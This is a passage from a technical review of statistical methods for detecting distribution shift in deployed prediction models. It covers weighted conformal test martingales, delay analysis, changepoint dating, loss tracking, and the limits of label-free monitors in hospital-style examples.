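CIFAR-10-C is a standard collection of small photographs, such as pictures of cats and trucks, with artificial damage at five levels of severity. Damage of this kind is a covariate shift, because a brighter picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Prinster and colleagues changed the brightness and mixed the damaged pictures with clean ones in four different ways:

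| Damage to the new images | Clean images in the mix | Standard martingale | Weighted martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | no alarm | no alarm |
| level 1 | over 50% | quick alarm | no alarm |
| level 3 | 40% | – | wealth rises, no alarm |
| level 5 | 30% | – | alarm |

As intended, the weighted martingale tolerates a mild shift and raises an alarm over a severe one. However, the curves are averages over only five runs. The severity of the damage also rose together with the share of damaged images, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

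Two details in the appendix also complicate the comparison. To improve the weight estimates, Prinster and colleagues mixed some damaged test images into the clean validation data, so the weighted method had examples of the damage before the change point. They write that this is not clearly visible in the martingales' paths, but a monitor wouldn't have this advantage if the damage were new. The appendix also reports that the unweighted method's performance measures fell quickly at every level of damage, including level 1, so the standard martingale's alarm at that level may have been warranted for someone using the unweighted predictions.

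A larger comparison covered all types of corruption, again with mild mixtures as the benign cases, and added MNIST-C, a set of damaged handwritten digits. It used ten random seeds:

| Average number of | Martingale | MNIST-C | CIFAR-10-C, level 1 | CIFAR-10-C, level 3 | CIFAR-10-C, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unnecessary alarms | weighted | 7.3 | 12.2 | – | – |
| | standard | 25.4 | 34.3 | – | – |
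| missed alarms | weighted | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| | standard | 2.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

Weighting cut unnecessary alarms to about a third. It missed slightly more alarms on MNIST-C and at level 1 of CIFAR-10-C, and slightly fewer at levels 3 and 5. At level 1 it was a little slower, with an average delay of 188.0 images compared with 176.5 without weighting, but it was faster in the other three settings. This is roughly what one would expect, since a monitor that adjusts for part of the change in its data loses some sensitivity to small changes.

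The figures are hard to interpret beyond that. The table gives average numbers of alarms but not the totals they are out of, so a reader can't turn them into error rates. It also lists missed alarms for level 1, although the text uses level 1 as an example of a shift that should raise no alarm.

The better results at level 5 are more surprising, since weights are supposed to remove evidence of covariate shift. For several kinds of severe damage, the weighted martingale raised an alarm quickly, while the standard one never did. The penalty for uninformative prediction sets may partly explain this, because it applies only to the weighted martingale and grows with the severity of the shift. Testing a version without the penalty would have settled the question, but Prinster and colleagues don't report one.

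### When the classifier cannot learn the ratio

A classifier that is too simple can make a benign shift trigger an alarm. Suppose a hospital begins to receive more very young and very old patients, and fewer in between. Logistic regression on age alone can only produce odds that rise or fall steadily with age, so it can't give extra weight to both groups at once.

Prinster and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a synthetic example in which no straight line separates old inputs from new. With logistic regression as the classifier, the prediction sets became somewhat narrower after the change, but not narrow enough. Coverage rose well above its target, and the weighted martingale raised an alarm. With a small neural network as the classifier on the same data, coverage stayed on target and there was no alarm. The alarm in the logistic regression case correctly rejected a null hypothesis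 that includes the estimated ratio, but it was not a sign that the model had become unsafe.

A classifier can also be too flexible for the amount of data. Leong (2026), in the preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran into this problem while studying four models that screen prompts to AI systems for harmful content. Leong didn't test WATCH but estimated density ratios in much the same way, by training logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones. Each prompt was represented by an embedding, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only 300 calibration prompts.

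Each prompt had so many numbers that logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly for three of the four models. It then gave every old prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so all 300 weights fell to 0.1, the lowest value the program allowed. Since only relative weights matter, equal weights are the same as no weights. The failure is easy to overlook because the effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which normally means that weighting has not reduced precision.

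WATCH would probably react differently to the same failure, because it also estimates a weight for the new prompt, whereas Leong fixed that weight at 1. If the new prompt were given a weight of 10, the highest value allowed, it would carry 10/(300 × 0.1 + 10), or 25%, of the total weight. At a target coverage of 90%, that is enough to make the prediction set include every label and to trigger the penalty. WATCH could then raise an alarm over a shift that a better weight estimate would have handled.

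A control experiment showed that part of the problem arises even without a shift. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source and trained the classifier to tell the two halves apart. It correctly classified 94% of its training prompts and did no better than chance on the rest, but it still pushed 30% of the weights to the minimum. WATCH has some protection against this because it estimates weights only after the input-only martingale shows evidence of a change.

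Leong compressed each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis and tested a shift to real jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an AI system into breaking its rules. Compression raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for one model, Llama Guard, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another, ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. These gains are weak evidence that the weights corrected a covariate shift, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. The collapse of the weights doesn't depend on the labels and is more relevant to WATCH.

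A separate check of the density ratio could catch such failures before they affect the main martingale. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes a sequential test of whether a given ratio makes the old inputs resemble the new ones within a tolerance the user sets, so a slightly wrong ratio can still pass. But the ratio has to be fixed beforehand, and WATCH changes its estimate with every case.

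### Simulated shifts and real streams

Prinster and colleagues simulated every shift in the WATCH experiments. They produced the covariate shifts in the tabular data by biased sampling, the concept shifts by altering labels as a function of chosen inputs, and the image shifts by using artificially damaged pictures. They therefore knew when each shift began and what caused it, which they needed to know to count missed alarms and check diagnoses. Simulation also made the test cases random draws, as the null hypothesis requires. They leave monitoring in real settings such as healthcare to future work.

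Real streams can trigger far more alarms than synthetic exchangeable data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a standard conformal test martingale to decide when to intervene in a program that corrects time-series models' forecasts. On synthetic exchangeable data, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real forecasting streams, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%, it raised an alarm in all 135 clean runs.

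Those alarms don't contradict the guarantee, which covers only exchangeable data. But a monitor that always raises an alarm can't help anyone decide when to intervene. Han and Qu did not test the weighted martingale. Its weights correct for a change in how common each input is, not for one observation's dependence on the last, so there is no reason to expect them to remove alarms caused by that dependence. Han and Qu recommend that methods for dependent data come with measurements of how often they raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital could measure this before deployment by running WATCH on stored records from a period in which it knows of no change.

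## How long detection takes

In the toy hospital, the linear bet on small p-values typically needs about 163 patients to detect the concept shift among the young if the shift begins on the first day of deployment. A later shift takes longer to detect because the martingale loses wealth before the shift, and because a calibration set that keeps growing starts to include patients from after the shift.

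### The cost of a quiet period

Before the concept shift, the linear bet loses an average of 0.045 of log wealth per patient, so after 1,000 patients the wealth is typically around 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Once the shift begins, the bet gains 0.0283 of log wealth per patient. Log wealth must then rise by 45.2 to bring the wealth back to 1, and by another 4.6 to bring it to 100. This takes about 1,760 patients, compared with 163 when starting from a wealth of 1.

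This calculation assumes a large calibration set that stays fixed. If new patients join the set, it gradually comes to resemble them. If it holds 1,000 patients when the shift begins, then after 1,000 more join, 37.5% of the set has a high score, halfway between the old rate of 30% and the new rate of 45%, and the average p-value has moved halfway back to 0.5. The linear bet stops gaining earlier, after about 660 new patients, because by then its edge is too small to make up for its running losses.

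WATCH stops adding to its calibration set when the input-only martingale raises an alarm. A pure concept shift doesn't change the input distribution, so that martingale usually raises no alarm, and the set keeps growing during the kind of shift the main martingale is meant to detect.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show how badly the Ville rule, which compares the wealth with a fixed threshold, can do after a long quiet period. In their example, scores are uniform on [0,1] for the first T cases, and then larger scores become more common, with a density proportional to eˣ. The bettor uses the bet that would be ideal if the calibration set contained only old scores. With p-values as defined here, that bet is

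h(p) = e^(0.5 − p) / 1.042

The martingale loses 0.0413 of log wealth per case before the change. After the change, each case can add at most 0.459, and only if its p-value is 0. If the change comes after T cases, the wealth therefore needs at least about 0.09T more cases (0.0413/0.459 = 0.09) to get back to 1, so the delay grows at least in proportion to T.

That lower bound assumes impossible luck. A more realistic estimate takes the growing calibration set into account. After s new cases, the expected gain from the next one is roughly

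0.082 · T/(T + s) − 0.0413

The total gain peaks at 0.0155T, when s is about 0.98T. This is less than the 0.0413T lost during the quiet period, so if T is large, the wealth typically never gets back to 1 and the Ville rule never raises an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove more generally that, for continuous scores and a single change, wealth under any fixed bet eventually shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as if nothing had changed.

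### Delays under CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules measure growth from more recent starting points, so a long period without a shift should delay them less. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct a case in which the delay of both rules grows at least as fast as the square root of the average run length, γ. The scores are uniform for the first √γ cases and then cluster around the middle of their range. The clustering is symmetric, so the average p-value stays at 0.5 and the bettor's linear bet has no expected gain. With probability tending to one as γ grows, neither rule raises an alarm within the next c√γ cases, where c is a positive constant.

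This example is weaker evidence against the two rules than it appears. The linear bet cannot detect the change, so any alarm would occur by chance, and the square root appears because the change is set to occur after √γ cases. With a single fixed bet, the ratio Mₜ/Mᵢ depends only on the bets made after case i, so earlier losses already have no effect on either rule.

Mixtures of bets have a more serious problem. In another example, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas again place the change after √γ cases and put half the money on the right bet and half on a milder bet in the wrong direction. Before the change, the right bet loses 0.0413 per case and the milder one 0.0104. If the average run length γ is a million, the change comes after 1,000 cases, when the right bet typically holds only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the money. Both rules depend on the growth of the total, so the right bet's gains have little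 effect until it catches up with the other bet, which typically takes more than 400 cases. The delay again grows at least as fast as √γ, even though this time the bettor had a suitable bet.

### Restarting the bets

The remedy is to start a new martingale before every case, so that one of them always begins right after the change, with no losses to recover. The monitor then adds up their values:

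Sₜ = w₁ · M₁,ₜ + w₂ · M₂,ₜ + … + wₜ · Mₜ,ₜ

Here Mₖ,ₜ is the growth in capital from the bets from case k to case t, and wₖ is the initial capital of the martingale that starts at case k. These *restart weights* divide the initial capital among the possible times of the change. They are unrelated to the density-ratio weights, which determine how much each calibration patient counts.

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas choose

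wₖ = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k)

These weights add up to exactly 1, the most that Ville's bound allows, and shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. To reach a threshold c, a martingale with starting capital w has to grow by a factor of c/w. If it starts right after T quiet cases, the extra growth it needs is about log T + 2 log log T on the log scale. Dividing the total by the growth rate gives the delay. For large T and the best possible bet, this is approximately

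log T / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change.

The next table gives rough delays for the concept shift in the toy hospital, with a threshold of 100 and a large, fixed calibration set. It also includes the Composite Jumper, the betting strategy that WATCH uses.

| Uneventful patients before the shift | One linear bet | Composite Jumper | Linear bet with restarts |
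|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 230 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 1,760 | 580 | 540 |
| 10,000 | 16,100 | 650 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 160,000 | 860 | 740 |

The Composite Jumper detects a shift almost as quickly as the restarted monitor because it keeps moving money from its non-betting accounts into fresh bets. Its delay still grows in proportion to the length of a very long quiet period, but so slowly that few hospitals would notice. The criticism of the Ville rule therefore applies fully to a single fixed bet but much less to WATCH.

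For a target average run length γ, every martingale starts with a capital of 1, and the delay is about log γ / KL. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector can improve on the leading term of either formula, even if it is designed with full knowledge of both distributions. For the average run length, the result covers only detectors that also keep early false alarms rare. The results are asymptotic and apply to changes that come late enough for the monitor to have learned what normal data look like.

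### Learning which bet to make

The best bet depends on the distribution after the change, which nobody knows in advance. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore learn it from the p-values. They divide the stream into short blocks and draw a histogram of the p-values in each one. In the next block, they reorder the possible ranks so that the most common ones in the histogram come last. If the change persists, high ranks will be more common than low ones, so the bettor needs only bets that favour high ranks.

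The rearrangement may depend on earlier p-values but not on the raw data. A score learned from the raw data could give 0 to every value that has appeared before and 1 to every new value. With continuous data, each new case would then have the highest score so far, and the bettor could profit even though nothing had changed.

Learning can't recover information that the original score has discarded. If the score doesn't preserve the likelihood ratio, the KL in the formulas is the smaller divergence between the score distributions, and the delay is longer, as in the toy hospital when the score ignores age. The optimality theorem starts from a score that gives every possible case its own number, so that the method can reach the best possible delay for the full data. In the toy hospital, four numbers are enough, one for each combination of age group and high or low error. A detailed patient record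 can also have its own number in principle, but the theorem doesn't specify how long a hospital would have to wait before the method detected shifts that quickly, since that depends on both distributions.

The full method also takes a lot of computation. As Bhattacharyya and Ramdas write it, the algorithm updates about 500,000 bets for the thousandth case alone.

### Simulated gains from restarting

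Bhattacharyya and Ramdas tested a simpler version, with restarts but without the learned ranks. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and raised the average of normally distributed scores by 1.2 standard deviations. When the change came after 2,000 cases, the restarted monitor detected it in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 34.5 cases. The ordinary martingale didn't detect it in any run, although monitoring continued for another 10,000 cases. For the latest change points they tested, the two methods' median delays differed by a factor of about 350.

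Two features of the simulation make that factor hard to interpret. If a monitor raised no alarm, the simulation recorded its delay as the full monitoring period after the change, which was always five times as long as the quiet period. The factor therefore depends on when monitoring stopped. The simulation also used an unusually aggressive bet, a power bet with κ = 0.15, which loses about 1.05 of log wealth per quiet case, 23 times as much as the linear bet. After 2,000 quiet cases, the ordinary martingale's wealth was typically around 10⁻⁹⁰⁹, whereas a jumper would have kept far more of its wealth.

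Restarting the monitor doesn't stop the calibration set from absorbing new data. When the change came after 250 cases, the restarted monitor detected it in only 28% of runs. With so few cases from before the change, the later ones soon made up much of the calibration set.

These results all concern unweighted p-values. The restarted monitor's false-alarm guarantee would also hold for weighted p-values that are independent and uniform under their null hypothesis. The delay formulas would no longer apply, because WATCH updates its density ratio with every case, and the evidence from the next case depends on how accurate the latest estimate is. Prinster and colleagues leave the efficiency of weighted martingales to future work.

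### Finding out when the change happened

An alarm comes some time after the change, so whoever investigates it needs to know when the change happened to decide which patients to recheck. The wealth alone doesn't give a reliable date. In *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) use further conformal martingales to construct a range of plausible dates.

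The change can be dated by testing every case t up to the alarm as a candidate for the first case after it. One martingale starts at t and runs forward to the alarm. If the change came later than t, this stretch contains both old and new data, and the wealth tends to grow. Another martingale starts just before t and runs backward to the beginning of the stream. Its wealth tends to grow if the change came earlier than t. Candidates that pass the forward test give a lower bound on the date of the change, those that pass the backward test give an upper bound, and those that pass both give a two-sided range.

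A test with error probability α drops a candidate when the wealth exceeds

1 / (α · rₜ)

where rₜ is the probability that the detector would have reached case t without an alarm if nothing had changed. The factor rₜ is there because the guarantee covers only alarms that come after the change. By Ville's inequality, the chance of dropping the true date is at most α · rₜ. The chance that the detector is still running at that date is rₜ, so dividing one by the other leaves a conditional error of at most α.

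If the hospital uses the Ville rule with a threshold of 100, rₜ is at least 0.99, and the hospital can use 0.99 because underestimating rₜ is safe. For α = 5%, a candidate drops out when its wealth exceeds about 20.2. Given that the alarm came after the change, each one-sided bound has at least a 95% probability of being correct. Without that condition, the probability is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. A detector that controls only the average run length can't provide an unconditional guarantee, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

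The hospital can count patients before the lower bound as part of the old regime and retrain the model on those after the upper bound. The method assumes nothing about the data's distribution except exchangeability within each period, so it suits a single abrupt change better than a strain that spreads gradually over several months. It dates a change in the scores but does not show whether a covariate shift or a concept shift caused it.

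### Betting on the loss itself

The main alternative to a conformal martingale is to track the model's loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas use held-out labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the original risk. They then use new cases to calculate a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid under continual checking. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance ε. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also tests directly whether the risk is too high.

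The lower bound can come from a betting game. If b is the upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance, the wealth changes with each case by the factor

1 + λ · (loss − b)

where λ is a nonnegative stake, small enough to keep the factor from becoming negative. The bet has a positive expected gain only if the average loss exceeds b.

In the toy hospital, the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the label. The concept shift raises the miss rate from 30% to 45%. If the hospital knew the original rate exactly and set no tolerance, the wealth from the best bet on the loss would reach 100 after about 92 patients. The best bet on the p-values would take just as long, because the two-valued score shows only whether the set missed the label.

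However, the hospital doesn't know the original rate exactly. With 1,000 held-out patients, an upper bound on that rate with a 1% chance of error is about 33.4%. Using this bound raises the time to reach 100 to about 159 patients, and a tolerance of two percentage points raises it to about 235. In return, the loss tracker has no expected gain when the harmless influx of young patients lowers the miss rate to 14%.

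Finer scores give the conformal martingale an advantage. A miss only shows that an error was larger than the cutoff, while a p-value also shows how the error ranks among the others. If typical errors grow, p-values shift across the whole range, and the martingale can grow even when the prediction set still contains the label. But this sensitivity can also set off an alarm when coverage hasn't changed.

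### Measured delays

Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on the three tabular data sets from their adaptation experiments. They simulated a concept shift 100 cases after deployment and averaged the delay over 200 random seeds. For one comparison, they limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. For the other, they set the average run length to 20,000 cases. The loss tracker had no tolerance, so any increase in the miss rate counted as harm. The table shows the average delays, in cases, for monitors of weighted prediction sets:

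| Guarantee | Monitor | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | weighted martingale | 115.8 | 190.0 | 173.2 |
| | loss tracker | 536.6 | 602.5 | 802.9 |
| Average run length | weighted martingale, Shiryaev–Roberts | 102.1 | 155.6 | 142.8 |
| | loss tracker, checked after every case | 111.3 | 154.3 | 192.9 |
| | loss tracker, checked every 50 cases | 196.5 | 241.2 | 289.1 |

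With a limit on the false-alarm probability, the weighted martingale detected the shift three to five times as fast as the loss tracker. The gap is far larger than the standard errors, which were below 9 cases for the martingale and about 24 to 31 for the tracker. On the medical data, the tracker was somewhat faster with unweighted prediction sets, taking 475.2 cases, but the martingale was still about four times as fast.

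When the monitors had to meet a target average run length, their detection times were much closer. Prinster and colleagues describe their method as significantly faster, but the table clearly supports this only for the superconductor data, at least against the tracker that checks after every case. On the bicycle data, the tracker was 1.3 cases faster, well within the standard errors of about 6 cases. On the medical data, the martingale was 9.2 cases faster, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.8. A hospital that can tolerate occasional false alarms may therefore detect shifts almost as quickly by tracking the loss.

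Weighting made almost no difference to how long the martingale took to detect the shift. On the medical data, the standard martingale needed 114.8 cases and the weighted one 115.8, and the differences on the other two data sets were similarly small. This is expected under a pure concept shift, which leaves the correct density ratio at 1.

The experiment also introduced the change after only 100 cases, so the martingales had little time to lose wealth, and a calibration set of thousands of records could absorb a few hundred new cases with little effect. The table therefore doesn't show how either approach would perform after a year of uneventful monitoring.

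### Running time

Prinster and colleagues also measured computing time, in a similar experiment with the change after 200 cases and 20 random seeds. The figures are in seconds:

| Monitor | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted martingale | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| loss tracker, false-alarm probability | 7.65 | 10.26 | 9.93 |
| weighted martingale, Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
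| loss tracker, average run length, every case | 81.75 | 138.11 | 215.72 |
| loss tracker, average run length, every 50 cases | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The loss tracker that detected shifts almost as quickly as the martingale took more than a hundred times as long to compute. Its total running time grows with the square of the number of cases, while the martingale's grows in proportion to the number of cases. On a stream ten times as long, the tracker's 216 seconds for the superconductor data would become about six hours. That would matter for a busy online service but hardly for a hospital ward with twenty patients a day. Checking only every 50 cases made the tracker the fastest method to compute, but it then took longer to detect a shift.

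### What the delays leave out

The comparison favors the method that more quickly detects shifts Prinster and colleagues had already chosen as harmful. Because the tolerance was zero, it couldn't show a loss tracker's main advantage, the ability to ignore changes too small to matter. Given enough cases, a conformal martingale can raise an alarm when coverage drops by half a percentage point, or when a concept shift improves the predictions.

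A fuller comparison would include small and harmless concept shifts and count the unnecessary alarms. It would also repeat the harmful shifts with a realistic tolerance, which would probably make the tracker even slower.

Measuring delay in cases also overstates the practical difference between the monitors when labels arrive late. Suppose the medical data came from a ward with twenty patients a day. The martingale's 116 cases would take about 6 days and the loss tracker's 537 about 27. If each label took 90 days to arrive, the alarms would come after about 96 and 117 days. The martingale would still be three weeks faster, but most of each delay would be the wait for labels.

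## What cannot be told apart without labels

WATCH's main martingale scores prediction errors, so it needs a label for every case. Until labels arrive, a hospital can run only the martingale based on inputs, or a similar one that scores the model's outputs, such as the predicted length of stay. The outputs add no information beyond the inputs, since the model computes them from the inputs.

WATCH's diagnosis table uses two martingales, and without labels the hospital can compute only the input-only one. If that martingale has reached its threshold, the hospital can't tell whether the weights have corrected for the change or the predictions have failed. If it hasn't, the hospital can't tell a concept shift from no shift at all.

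### Two worlds with the same inputs

A cleverer monitor would not solve this problem. A *label-free monitor* is any alarm rule that uses inputs and model outputs but no true labels from deployment. Consider two worlds in which the stream of inputs has the same distribution but the labels depend on the inputs in different ways. By case t, a label-free monitor has only this to work with:

- the calibration data, which date from before the change and have the same distribution in both worlds;
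- the inputs X₁, …, Xₜ, which have the same joint distribution in both worlds;
- the model's outputs, which depend only on the inputs;
- any random numbers it generates, which don't depend on the world.

Taken together, these have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The alarm depends on nothing else, so

P(alarm by case t in world A) = P(alarm by case t in world B)

This is true for every t, so waiting longer doesn't help. It is also true of monitors that track the model's confidence, combine dozens of signals or train further models on the new inputs, because they all use the same information.

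Suppose the change is harmless in world A and harmful in world B. An alarm is equally likely in both worlds, but it is unnecessary in A and correct in B. A monitor with at most a 1% chance of an alarm in A therefore has at most a 1% chance of detecting the harm in B, and one that detects the harm 90% of the time also raises an alarm in A 90% of the time.

In the toy hospital, the share of young patients rises from 50% to 90% in both worlds. Nothing else changes in world A, so coverage rises from 70% to 86%. In world B, the chance of a high score for a young patient also rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so 41% of all scores are high and coverage falls to 59%. An input-only martingale that scores age typically reaches 100 after about 28 patients in either world. With labels, the weighted martingale can tell the worlds apart, since it stays low in A and reaches 100 after about 57 patients in B.

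The same concept shift can also happen without the influx:

| | Mix of ages unchanged | 90% young |
|---|---|---|
| Labels depend on age as before | coverage 70% | coverage 86% |
| High scores among the young rise to 0.4 | coverage 55% | coverage 59% |
| Input-only martingale, threshold 100 | at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | alarm after about 28 patients |

A monitor that doesn't use labels can distinguish the columns but not the rows. In the left-hand column, coverage drops by 15 percentage points, yet the monitor raises alarms no more often than its false-alarm rate.

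The proof requires the whole stream of inputs to have the same distribution in both worlds, and feedback can break that condition. If wrong predictions lead doctors to send patients home too early, the hospital will see more readmissions in world B than in world A. A monitor could then detect the harm indirectly, but only after it has affected patients.

### What the inputs reveal about each kind of shift

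A pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a monitor without labels cannot detect it. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that only covariate shifts and mixtures of covariate and concept shift can be detected without labels. With a mixture, the monitor responds only to the covariate part. World B is a mixture, and its alarm comes no sooner than world A's.

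A monitor can detect a covariate shift if its score is sensitive to the shift, but the inputs don't show whether a concept shift also occurred. The change in inputs may also not matter in practice. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

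Label shift usually shows in the inputs, because a change in how common each label is also changes the mix of inputs. Suppose 80% of flu patients have a cough and 20% of other patients do. If the share of flu patients rises from 10% to 30%, the share of coughing patients rises from 26% to 38%. A hospital that knows this is a pure label shift can calculate from the 38% that 30% of its patients have flu.

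But an allergy season could produce the same 38% if flu stays at 10% and the share of other patients who cough rises from 20% to 33%. The chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31% to 63% in the flu wave but falls to 21% in the allergy season, so the model needs correcting in opposite directions. A hospital that assumes label shift will correct for a flu wave in both cases, and it can't test that assumption from the inputs alone.

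A label shift can also be hard to detect. If two conditions produce nearly the same symptoms, one can replace the other and the inputs will hardly change.

### Experiments with injected shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested these distinctions on ten data sets with CALD, a label-free monitor they developed. To create concept shift, they swapped the class labels of the test cases according to a fixed scheme and left the inputs unchanged. To create label shift, they changed how often each class appeared and kept the inputs within each class as before.

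They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that the monitor finds a random shifted batch more suspicious than a random unshifted one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. These are five of the ten data sets:

| Data set | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, label shift | AUROC, concept shift | Accuracy lost to the concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
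| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten data sets, the concept shift changed the AUROC by at most 0.03, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The exception was Covertype, a data set on forest types. There the test procedure sampled cases by class, so the relabelling slightly changed which inputs it drew, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the detection to this change. The high AUROC for UCI Heart without any shift comes from an oddity in how the original data were split.

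CALD detected the label shift with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven data sets. It missed the shift on Bank Marketing and on a data set of diabetes readmissions, where the classes have similar inputs. The label shifts barely changed accuracy, yet CALD detected them better than the other shifts in this experiment, which did more damage.

The experiment used only two random seeds, but more would hardly matter for the concept shift. The monitor received the same kind of inputs with and without the shift, so the result was inevitable and mainly confirms that the researchers ran the test correctly. The same is true of Solozobov's larger experiment on 1.37 million loans over 11 years. A pure concept shift changed none of its four label-free measures, which tracked the model's scores, its inputs and two aspects of its confidence.

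### Why the inputs don't determine the harm

An identity that Nguyen and colleagues prove shows what is missing. Let r(x, y) be the ratio of the new to the old probability of an input and label together. The loss of accuracy is then

accuracy before − accuracy after = E[ (r(X,Y) − 1) · I(the model is wrong about X, Y) ]

with the expectation taken over the original data. Only cases that the model gets wrong contribute. A shift that moves cases around among correct predictions has no direct effect, and one that makes the model's typical mistakes rarer improves accuracy.

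In the toy hospital, a high score plays the part of a mistake. Originally, 5% of patients are young with a high score and 25% are old with a high score. In world A, the ratio is 1.8 for every young patient and 0.2 for every old one, so the error rate changes by

0.8 × 5% − 0.8 × 25% = −16 percentage points

In world B, young patients with a high score become 7.2 times as common, and those with a low score only 1.2 times. The change is now 6.2 × 5% − 0.8 × 25% = +11 points. Without labels, the hospital can estimate only the average ratio for young patients. In world B this is 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.8, the same as in world A.

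Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the identity that a monitor based on the inputs cannot be perfectly calibrated to harm. The identity describes only the loss of accuracy, so this conclusion also depends on the two-worlds argument, which shows that shifts with the same inputs can have different ratios r(x, y).

Any label-free method that claims to judge harm therefore has to add an assumption about how labels relate to inputs.

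### Predicting the model's errors

One such assumption is that errors still depend on the inputs in the same way as before. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors and uses the estimates in place of the true errors.

An error estimator for the toy hospital would learn from the calibration set that the error rate is 10% for young patients and 50% for old ones. When 90% of patients are young, it predicts an overall error rate of 14%, which is right in world A. When 87.5% are old, it predicts 45%, which is also right if only the age mix has changed. The estimator can therefore distinguish a harmless covariate shift from a harmful one, which the input-only martingale can't do. In world B it still predicts 14%, although the true rate is 41%.

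The weighted calibration set in WATCH gives the same 14%, because both methods combine the old error rates with the new mix of ages. WATCH therefore also has a label-free forecast of its error rate. Its main martingale then uses labels to test that forecast, which a label-free method cannot do.

An estimator can also fail without a concept shift. If patients arrive who are much older than anyone in the calibration data, both the estimator and the original model have to extrapolate, and the estimator won't necessarily do it better. Solozobov notes, in a list of label-free signals and their blind spots, that the model supplying the substitute labels can also drift.

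### Forcing a model to disagree with itself

Another group of methods measures how easily a second model could disagree with the first without losing accuracy on the original data. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Detectron (2023) trains a small ensemble of models under this constraint and detects shift from how often they disagree with the original model on the new cases. If the original data largely determine the answers on those cases, the ensemble can't disagree much.

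Suppose the toy hospital's label is yes or no, and a high score means a wrong prediction. A second model could reverse every prediction for old patients without losing accuracy, because it would still be right half the time. Reversing the predictions for young patients would cut its accuracy on them from 90% to 10%. The second model can therefore disagree with the first only on old patients, who make up 50% of the original cases, 10% after the influx of young people, and 87.5% in a mostly old population. Disagreement correctly falls when the covariate shift is harmless and rises when it is harmful. In world B, disagreement also falls to 10%, because the labelled examples that constrain the second model come from before the concept shift.

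D3M, a 2025 method from the same line of work, has explicit guarantees for both its false-alarm rate and its detection rate. The two-worlds proof implies that the detection guarantee can't cover harmful shifts that leave the input distribution unchanged.

CALD adapts the idea to TabPFN and TabICL, two models that take a table of labelled examples as context and predict new rows without further training. It works in four steps:

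1. It sets aside a small set of labelled cases from the original data, the *anchor*.
2. For a new batch of 128 unlabelled cases, it briefly retrains the final layers of the model with two goals: to predict the anchor's labels correctly and to contradict the model's own earlier predictions on the batch.
3. It records the loss on the anchor after 50 training steps.
4. It compares this loss with the losses from 50 batches of original data, and raises an alarm if the new loss falls among the lowest 5%.

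A low loss on the anchor is a warning sign that the new batch may be very different from the original data. When it is, the model can change its predictions on the batch without affecting the anchor, so the loss falls further. The loss stays high if the batch resembles the original data, because the two goals then conflict.

If the user fixes the settings beforehand, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This limit applies to a single batch and, unlike the guarantee of a conformal test martingale, doesn't cover repeated testing.

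### How well disagreement tracks harm

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other label-free measures on 14 naturally occurring or standard benchmark shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven harmful and seven benign.

With the better of the two models, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% for the other. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches for four of the benign shifts, but for two others, in data on bank marketing and diabetes readmissions, it raised an alarm on more than 90% of batches. A monitor based on distances to the nearest neighbours, which resembles the score in WATCH's input-only martingale, also did well on six of the harmful shifts. But it raised an alarm on nearly every batch for five of the seven benign ones.

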